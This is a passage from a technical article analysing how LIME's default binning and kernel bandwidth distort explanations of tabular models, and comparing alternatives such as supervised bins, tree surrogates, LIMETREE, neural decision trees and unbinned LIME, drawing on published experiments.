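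This matters for decision trees because a tree is a collection of such regions. CART, a standard method for building trees, splits the data on one feature at a time. Each leaf therefore covers a rectangular region and gives a constant output v there. The limit coefficients of a tree are the sums of the contributions from its leaves. For one leaf, let aₖ be the share of values drawn from the explained row's bin in feature k that satisfy the leaf's condition on that feature, and bₖ the corresponding share of values drawn from the other bins. The leaf contributes

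v × (aⱼ − bⱼ) × Πₖ (α aₖ + (1 − α) bₖ)

to the coefficient of feature j, where the product runs over all features except j. If the leaf is far from the explained row in feature k, aₖ is zero, but the term (1 − α)bₖ keeps the contribution alive.

Each additional condition makes the product smaller. A leaf that restricts two other features to one non-matching quartile each contributes about a sixteenth of v, and a leaf that restricts five contributes about a thousandth. Leaves with few conditions therefore cause the largest errors, but a deep tree has many leaves whose small contributions can add up. A random forest averages its trees' outputs, so its limit coefficients are the averages of the trees' coefficients and include the same distant influences.

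Garreau and von Luxburg checked their predictions for CART trees by running LIME 100 times, and the resulting coefficients agreed with the theoretical values. The default procedure is therefore expected to produce the misleading coefficients, and averaging over more runs would not correct them.

Smooth models can show the same effect. A Gaussian kernel is a bell-shaped bump around a point and a product of one factor per feature. If the bump is centered near the explained row's value for one feature, that feature can get a large coefficient even where the model is almost flat.

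### How local the default is

These errors are larger because most samples don't resemble the row being explained. With four equally likely bins and twelve features, a sample matches the row on an average of three features, and only about one sample in 20 matches on six or more.

The default weights hardly change this. The default bandwidth of 0.75√d is 75% of the largest possible distance between two binary vectors (Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2023, *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*). For twelve features, these weights raise α from 0.25 to 0.264, so the average number of matches rises from 3 to about 3.2.

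A coefficient for income therefore describes how the model's prediction changes when income moves into or out of its bin for people who differ from the applicant in about eight of the eleven other features. In the limit of a large bandwidth, the other features of the explained row drop out of the formula. Everyone in the same income bin would then get the same income coefficient, whatever their age, occupation or debts. A table with twelve features and four bins each would have 48 different coefficients, and LIME would combine these into explanations for every applicant.

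The default weights make the result depend somewhat on the other features, but for many models it will be close to this limit. A tabular LIME explanation is then mostly a summary of how the model responds to each column across the whole table, looked up for the explained row's bins. It can still be useful, particularly if the model roughly adds up separate effects for each column, but it gives little information about a combination of circumstances specific to one applicant.

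Even this broad summary may fit poorly when the model has interactions. Patel's random forest used twelve columns, four of them numerical. With LIME's default quartile bins, the surrogate's median R² was 0.620, so it left about 38% of the weighted variation unexplained for a typical person.

### What changing the bandwidth does

The obvious remedy, a smaller bandwidth, doesn't change LIME's coefficients when the model adds up separate effects, because the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the others. When the model has interactions, a smaller bandwidth can reverse the sign of a coefficient.

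Suppose a model rates wines by acidity and sugar. It gives a 1 if both values are in the explained wine's bins or both are outside them, and a 0 otherwise. Moving only the explained wine's acidity out of its bin would lower the output from 1 to 0, so locally the acidity raises the wine's rating. The limit coefficient of acidity is 2α − 1. At the default bandwidth for two features, 1.06, α is 0.34 and the coefficient is −0.32. At half that bandwidth, α is 0.66 and the coefficient is 0.33.

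The default gives the wrong sign because the sugar is outside its bin in about two thirds of the weighted samples, and in those samples a matching acidity lowers the output. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that some coefficients changed sign as they varied the bandwidth on the Wine data, a real dataset of chemical measurements of wines. A user who saw the results for only one bandwidth would have no reason to suspect that the direction of the effect depended on it.

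A smaller bandwidth also leaves LIME with too little data. The table shows what happens with twelve features, quartile bins and 5,000 samples.

| Bandwidth | Average matches after weighting, out of 12 | Combined weight of the random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 (default) | 3.2 | about 2,580 |
| 1.00 | 4.3 | 75 |
| 0.67 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.39 | 10.8 | 0.001 |

At a bandwidth of 0.67, the average weighted sample still differs from the explained row in half its features, yet the random samples have a combined weight of only about 1, the same as the explained row alone. With so little total weight, the ridge penalty dominates the fit, which is the problem Tan and colleagues described for images. LIME would need more than eleven million samples to restore its default combined weight.

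*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports both problems in LIME's explanations of a random forest trained on wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero because nearly all the weight was on the wine being explained. Increasing the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Binning was switched off in these experiments, but the loss of usable samples has the same cause as it does with quantile bins.

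Users can also reduce the effective bandwidth unintentionally. They can change the distance when they call explain_instance in the *lime package*, but they set the bandwidth separately, when they create the explainer. To test the effect of changing only the distance, Barrera-Vicent and colleagues explained a random forest trained on breast cancer data with 30 features, first with the default Euclidean distance and then with the Manhattan distance, which for binary vectors is the number of features that are off.

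A row that differs in 22 features has a Euclidean distance of 4.7 but a Manhattan distance of 22, so the same bandwidth gives it a far smaller weight under the Manhattan distance. The explained row would then outweigh all the random samples together by more than ten to one. Stability fell from 99.4 to 9.5, on a scale where 100 means the coefficients agree fully between runs, and features moved by an average of 8.7 places in the ranking.

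When Barrera-Vicent and colleagues scaled the bandwidth to the new distance, using 0.75d instead of 0.75√d, stability returned to 99.4 and the average shift in the ranking fell to 0.2 places. The coefficients were stable again because the fit covered most of the table, as it had before. High stability at the default bandwidth is therefore not evidence that an explanation is local, or that its coefficients would keep their signs at a narrower bandwidth.

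## What binning discards, and the alternatives to quantile bins

Changing the bandwidth can't restore the information LIME drops when it turns samples into ones and zeros. Tabular LIME first treats all values in a bin as equal, then merges all the bins except the explained row's into a single "off" state. For an applicant aged 41, ages 38 and 47 therefore look the same because they fall in the applicant's bin, and ages 25 and 60 look the same because they fall outside it.

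Sokol and Flach point out that the merging can erase distinctions made by even carefully chosen bins. Two features with three bins each divide the data into nine boxes, but the ones and zeros distinguish only four combinations. Ten features with quartile bins produce about a million boxes but only 1,024 combinations.

The lender's model that rejects everyone over 45 illustrates how much information each step can discard. Sokol and Flach judge bins by their Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from the same group have different outcomes. It is 0 if every group contains only rejections or only acceptances. The average impurity for the worked example's age bins and an applicant aged 41 is as follows.

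| What the surrogate could use | Average Gini impurity |
|---|---|
| The exact age | 0 |
| Which of the four quartile bins the age is in | 0.08 |
| Only whether the age is over 37 and up to 48 | 0.41 |
| Nothing about age | 0.42 |

The four bins keep most of the information about the decision, but merging three of them loses nearly all of it. The loss depends on which row is being explained. For a 55-year-old, the component is "age is over 48", the model rejects everyone in that bin, and the impurity is only 0.09.

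### How sample counts enter the coefficients

Sokol and Flach worked out what least squares does with the ones and zeros that remain. Take two features, age and income, and let n₁₁ be the number of samples with both on, n₁₀ the number with only age on, n₀₁ the number with only income on, and n the total. If all samples have equal weight, the constant β₀ and the coefficients β₁ (age) and β₂ (income) solve three equations:

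β₀ + β₁ (n₁₁ + n₁₀)/n + β₂ (n₁₁ + n₀₁)/n = average output over all samples

β₀ + β₁ + β₂ n₁₁/(n₁₁ + n₁₀) = average output with age on

β₀ + β₁ n₁₁/(n₁₁ + n₀₁) + β₂ = average output with income on

Each equation makes the surrogate's average prediction match the black-box model's average output over one group of samples. The explanation depends on the model only through these three averages, and on the bins only through the averages and the counts. Two sets of bins with the same averages and proportions therefore produce the same explanation, even if one follows the model's decisions more closely than the other.

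When LIME draws the features independently, as it does by default, the solution for age has a simple form. Let q be the share of samples with income on. Then

β₁ = q × (effect of age when income is on) + (1 − q) × (effect of age when income is off),

where "effect" means the average output with age on minus the average with age off.

Suppose the model's average output is 0.9 when age and income are both on, 0.2 when only age is on, 0.3 when only income is on and 0.4 when neither is. Turning age on then raises the output by 0.6 if income is on and lowers it by 0.2 if income is off. The table gives the coefficients for 1,600 samples that fall into the four regions in different proportions.

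| Both on | Only age on | Only income on | Neither on | Age coefficient | Income coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 300 | 900 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 900 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The first row has the proportions that quartile bins produce. The model behaves the same way in all three rows, but age appears irrelevant in one and important in another.

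Sokol and Flach warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate an explanation. The training data determine how often each bin comes up, so with fixed bin edges, a lender could change the age coefficient by giving LIME training data in which the applicant's income range is rarer or more common. Quartile edges make this harder because they move with the data, which keeps each bin's share near a quarter. But moving the edges changes the averages instead.

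They incorrectly conclude that samples with every component off can affect only the constant, not the coefficients. Such samples would have no influence on a surrogate without a constant term. But LIME's surrogate has one, so its coefficients depend on the average over all samples. If the model's output for applicants who match on neither feature rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the age coefficient in the first row would fall from 0 to −0.3.

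### When three bins are enough

For a single explained row, only the two edges on either side of its value affect the ones and zeros. For an applicant aged 41, those edges are 37 and 48. The quartile edge at 31 separates two bins that both count as 0, so the surrogate would get the same zeros without it. Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three bins per feature (below, matching and above) need not improve an explanation. Without the edge at 31, LIME would draw ages below 37 from one bell curve instead of two. This would slightly change the ages drawn but would not remove any distinction that the surrogate can use.

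Deciles describe a value more closely than quartiles because the two edges around the value are closer together. The other seven edges contribute nothing to that explanation. A user could get the same benefit with three bins by placing edges at, say, 39 and 43. Quantile binning needs many edges to do this only because every row in the table shares the same set.

Sokol and Flach compare sharing bins across rows to dividing one photograph into superpixels and reusing the outlines on unrelated photographs. They recommend separate bins for each explained row. This makes explanations harder to compare, because "age is over 39 and up to 43" may appear in one applicant's explanation and "age is over 35 and up to 52" in another's. As with deciles, the coefficients are also less certain when the bins containing the row's values are narrower.

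### Bins that follow the model's predictions

Unlike quantile binning, supervised binning puts edges where the outcome changes. For the lender's model, a good supervised method would put an edge close to 45. An applicant aged 41 would then have the component "age is 45 or less", with a coefficient of −1 for rejection, and one aged 47 would have "age is over 45", with a coefficient of 1. Both coefficients would be correct, whereas the quartile bins gave both applicants −0.14.

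The outcome should be the black-box model's prediction, since that is what LIME explains. The Python package's entropy option produces such bins if the user supplies the model's predicted classes instead of the training labels. It still treats each column separately, so it can miss thresholds that matter only in combination. For example, if a model approves people whose income and debt are both high or both low, neither column may show a pattern by itself.

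A decision tree fitted to all the columns at once can find such combinations. Sokol and Flach compared how efficiently trees and quartile bins divide a table, using two classification datasets (wine and breast cancer) and two regression datasets (Boston house prices and diabetes progression). They measured how uniform the outcomes were in each region, with Gini impurity for classes and mean squared error for numbers, and averaged the results, weighting each region by its number of rows. They did this for whole datasets and for neighbourhoods containing all rows within 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

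Trees produced more uniform regions with fewer divisions. For the regression datasets, the table lists how many boxes the quartile bins occupied before any merging and how many leaves (final regions) a tree needed to do better.

| Dataset | Where the quartiles came from | Occupied boxes | Tree leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Whole dataset | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | Neighbourhood | 337 | 64 |
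| Diabetes | Whole dataset | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | Neighbourhood | 245 | 112 |

Trees were certain to have some advantage, because a regression tree chooses its splits to reduce squared error, which the test also measured, while quartiles ignore the outcome. The test therefore mainly shows the size of the advantage, and even that is hard to interpret for the diabetes data. The dataset has 442 patients, so with 428 boxes nearly every patient was alone in a box, and a box with one patient has no error by definition. The tree's 224 leaves held about two patients each, and both divisions have too many parts for a person to read.

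Sokol and Flach also ran this experiment without a black-box model, using the true outcomes in place of predictions. They argue that this doesn't affect the experiment's validity. The experiment is a fair test of how well each method can divide a table according to some set of outcomes. However, true outcomes include chance variation that a model's predictions usually smooth out, so the leaf counts could be quite different for an actual model. The experiment also produced only regions, not explanations, so it can't show that LIME's coefficients would improve.

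### Trees as both bins and surrogate

If a tree divides the table into suitable regions, it can replace the linear surrogate too. Its leaves reflect combinations of features, and nothing merges the regions afterwards. Sokol and colleagues illustrated this with a random forest trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. A linear surrogate without bins gave the two features coefficients of −1.10 and 0.69, which they say have no particular meaning. A tree surrogate for the same point gave the rule that the forest predicts "blue" if the first feature is at most 0.265 or the second is above 0.609. The tree also followed the forest's curved boundary more closely, though they had picked the point to make the contrast clear.

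The same paper recommends drawing samples directly as table rows near the explained row and binning them afterwards, if at all. This removes the step of generating a number for each sampled bin and lets the user choose any sampling method. Binning the rows afterwards still loses information, because rows with identical ones and zeros can get different outputs. Also, if the explained row is far from any decision boundary, local samples may all get the same prediction, leaving the surrogate nothing to learn. Drawing bin by bin avoids this more often because, as Garreau and von Luxburg note, it places samples in every part of the feature space.

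Sokol and Flach (2025) developed LIMETREE, a tree surrogate that explains several classes at once. Ordinary LIME explains each class separately, and these explanations can be hard to reconcile. LIMETREE fits one regression tree in which each leaf holds a probability for every class. All the explanations a user extracts, such as rules or statements about what would change the prediction, come from this tree, so they can't contradict one another.

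For images, a sufficiently large tree can reproduce the black-box model exactly, because each of the 2ᵈ binary vectors for d superpixels corresponds to one altered image and can have its own leaf. No tree can do this for binned tables, because a binary vector such as "age on, income off" covers many possible rows, and the tree can only predict their average. For the model that rejects everyone over 45, a tree that receives only the binary age component has two leaves, which predict 0.19 and 0.33. A linear surrogate makes the same two predictions. A tree that receives the ages themselves can split at 45 and make no errors.

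*LIMETREE* tested the binned version on the Wine and Forest Covertypes datasets, with 10,000 samples per explanation and quartiles computed from them. The trees reproduced the black-box models more faithfully than LIME at two thirds of LIME's complexity. This comparison favors the trees because it measures a tree's complexity by its depth as a share of the number of features, and a linear model's by its share of nonzero coefficients. Wine has 13 features, so two thirds is a depth of about nine. A tree of that depth can have up to 512 leaves, compared with a linear model's 13 coefficients for each class, although each path through the tree has at most nine splits.

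A pilot study on images with eight people suggests that readability is a concern. The participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, but they all rated LIME easy or very easy to use and LIMEtree difficult or very difficult. *LIMETREE* suggests that they misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident, though such a small study is only weak evidence for this.

### Neural decision trees

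Ordinary decision trees split at hard thresholds, so two nearly identical rows can land in different leaves and get different explanations, as they can with quantile bins. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) make the splits gradual. They fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples and rewrite it as a small neural network with the same splits. They then replace each hard split, which outputs −1 below its threshold and 1 above it, with the smooth curve tanh(γu), where u is the signed distance from the threshold and γ controls the steepness. Finally, they adjust all the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce the weighted squared error.

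They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets. The table gives R² for each surrogate and run-to-run stability for two of them. Stability is the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, where 1 means that the relative sizes of the coefficients stay the same.

| Dataset | Linear, R² | Tree, R² | Neural tree, R² | Linear, stability | Neural tree, stability |
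|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
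| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted best on seven of the eight datasets. Ordinary trees beat the linear surrogate on six but did much worse on Diabetes and Ames Housing, where the network's response was evidently close to linear and a tree needs many steps to approximate a slope. Changing the sampling can matter as much as changing the surrogate. In the same experiments, the linear GLIME method of Tan and colleagues outscored the neural tree on Breast Cancer (0.825) and Ames Housing (0.913).

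Soft splits are also harder to interpret. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used γ = 1 and describe the method for features scaled from 0 to 1. With these settings, a row that exceeds a threshold by a tenth of the feature's range gets an output of about 0.1, close to the midpoint between "no" and "yes", so a rule such as "age is over 45" describes the surrogate only loosely. A steeper curve would make the rule accurate again but would bring back the abrupt changes between neighbouring rows.

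These results can't show whether trees improve on LIME's quantile bins. As Bouyahia and Kalogeratos describe the method, the surrogates learn from the perturbed feature values without first converting them to ones and zeros, so the linear surrogate in the table appears to be LIME without its default bins.

### Bins made for one row

The R package localModel creates separate bins for each row it explains. It varies one numerical feature across its range while holding the other features at the row's values, and records how the black-box model's output changes. It then fits a small decision tree to this curve and uses the tree's thresholds as bin edges. The edges therefore depend on how the model responds to the feature, given the row's other values.

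This can prevent some of the misleading coefficients that come from distant parts of the table. In an earlier example, LIME gave age a coefficient of 0.25 for a high earner because age mattered for people with low incomes, even though this applicant's risk score would have been 0 at any age. The applicant's curve for age is flat, so a tree fitted to it finds no threshold, and there is no age range for a coefficient to apply to.

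The method can also miss features that matter. If either a high income or a large deposit is enough for approval, and the applicant has both, varying either one alone doesn't change the decision. Both curves are therefore flat, although the two features together determine the decision. The same problem occurs when a user hides redundant superpixels one by one.

### LIME without bins

The simplest way to avoid the losses from binning is not to bin. In the Python package, setting discretize_continuous to False makes LIME draw each numerical feature from a normal distribution and fit the surrogate to the standardised values. Each coefficient is then the change in output when the feature increases by one standard deviation. The R package iml also fits its linear surrogate to the actual values, and it uses real rows from the data, so it doesn't create impossible applicants.

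Slopes avoid several of the problems described earlier. For the model f(x) = λx with data spread evenly between −10 and 10, the coefficient is about 5.8λ whichever value is being explained. With quantile bins, it could be 0 or negative, depending on the value and the number of bins. But a slope can't describe a response that changes direction. If a model scores the youngest and oldest applicants as high risk and those in between as low risk, the slope may be close to zero, while a bin in the middle of the age range would get a clearly negative coefficient.

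Sokol and colleagues warn that switching off the bins also makes LIME less local, because the surrogate no longer compares the explained row's range with everything else, and only the proximity weights connect the fit to that row. The default bins provide little locality, as the calculations for twelve features showed, but a slope fitted across the whole table is even less specific to the row.

The setting has caused confusion in published comparisons. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argued that LIME describes a model's overall behaviour and overlooks local detail. Their alternative finds the nearest point where the predicted class changes and draws samples around it. They scored each surrogate, up to a maximum of 1, on how well it separated the model's predicted classes in a small sphere around the explained row. On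 credit data, their method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.70 for LIME with a narrower bandwidth. On half-moon data, narrowing the bandwidth alone raised LIME's score from 0.89 to 0.96, close to their method's 0.97.

Laugel and colleagues write that they used LIME's default parameters, but Sokol and colleagues point out that the experiments had binning switched off. The paper's description supports this, because LIME's samples come from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the data, and the plots show its decision boundaries as slanted straight lines. With default bins and two features, the surrogate can output only four different values, so its boundary would have to run along the bin edges. The general criticism still applies to default LIME, whose samples also cover the whole table, but the scores do not apply because they come from a different surrogate.

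### Binning the data before the model receives it

The experiment mentioned earlier rounded people's ages before passing them to a random forest. Patel reasonably switched off LIME's own bins, explaining that they would otherwise have binned age even in the control condition.

The forest was trained on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins that either had equal widths or held equal shares of the data. With three equal-width bins, everyone under about 41 became 29.2 years old. In every condition, Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with LIME and with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that runs the model on mixtures of the explained row and other real rows.

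The table shows the typical change in the age coefficient divided by the typical change between repeated runs on unaltered data. Values above 1 mean that binning had a larger effect than chance.

| Bins for age | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 3.23 | 59.43 |
| 5, equal width | 0.59 | 9.06 |
| 10, equal width | 0.06 | 3.43 |
| 3, quantile | 1.15 | 17.02 |
| 5, quantile | 0.99 | 9.89 |
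| 10, quantile | 0.10 | 2.38 |

LIME's age coefficient moved beyond the noise in only two conditions, both with three bins. Where the value was below 1, the difference between the binned and unbinned data was still real, because Patel used the same random seed for both, but a user who ran LIME once on each could not have told it from chance. The forest's predictions hardly changed, with at most 5.8% of the 120 people moving to a different predicted class.

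LIME's small response may not be a strength. A slope fitted over the whole range of ages averages out the steps that binning creates, because replacing ages with midpoints leaves the overall trend almost intact. Patel lists this averaging as one of several possible reasons for the small response. The slope would be just as insensitive if the steps mattered to the person concerned. LIME's greater random variation may also hide a real effect, and SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so they change whenever the prediction does.

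Patel then switched LIME's default quartile bins back on. For the original ages, the median R² rose from 0.545 to 0.623, and with the rounded ages it was between 0.619 and 0.624. The R² values with and without bins measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that bins make LIME's explanations more accurate. With bins, LIME draws different samples, weights them differently and fits the surrogate to different inputs. R² measures the surrogate's errors relative to the variation in the outputs, and that variation changes with the samples.

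A random forest also responds in steps, which ones and zeros can often fit better than a straight line can. A straight line fits better when the model's output changes at a steady rate. For the lender's score that rises steadily with income, R² was 0.13 with quartile bins and would be 1 without them. The forest's higher R² with bins therefore reflects the shape of its response, and the bins still discard the same information.

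Patel's results also show that a user who checks only R² can miss a change in a coefficient. With LIME's bins off, the median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions, including the one in which the age coefficient moved by more than three times the noise.

A coefficient also means something different with binning than without it, so readers can't compare the coefficients or R² values of two LIME studies unless both state whether binning was on.
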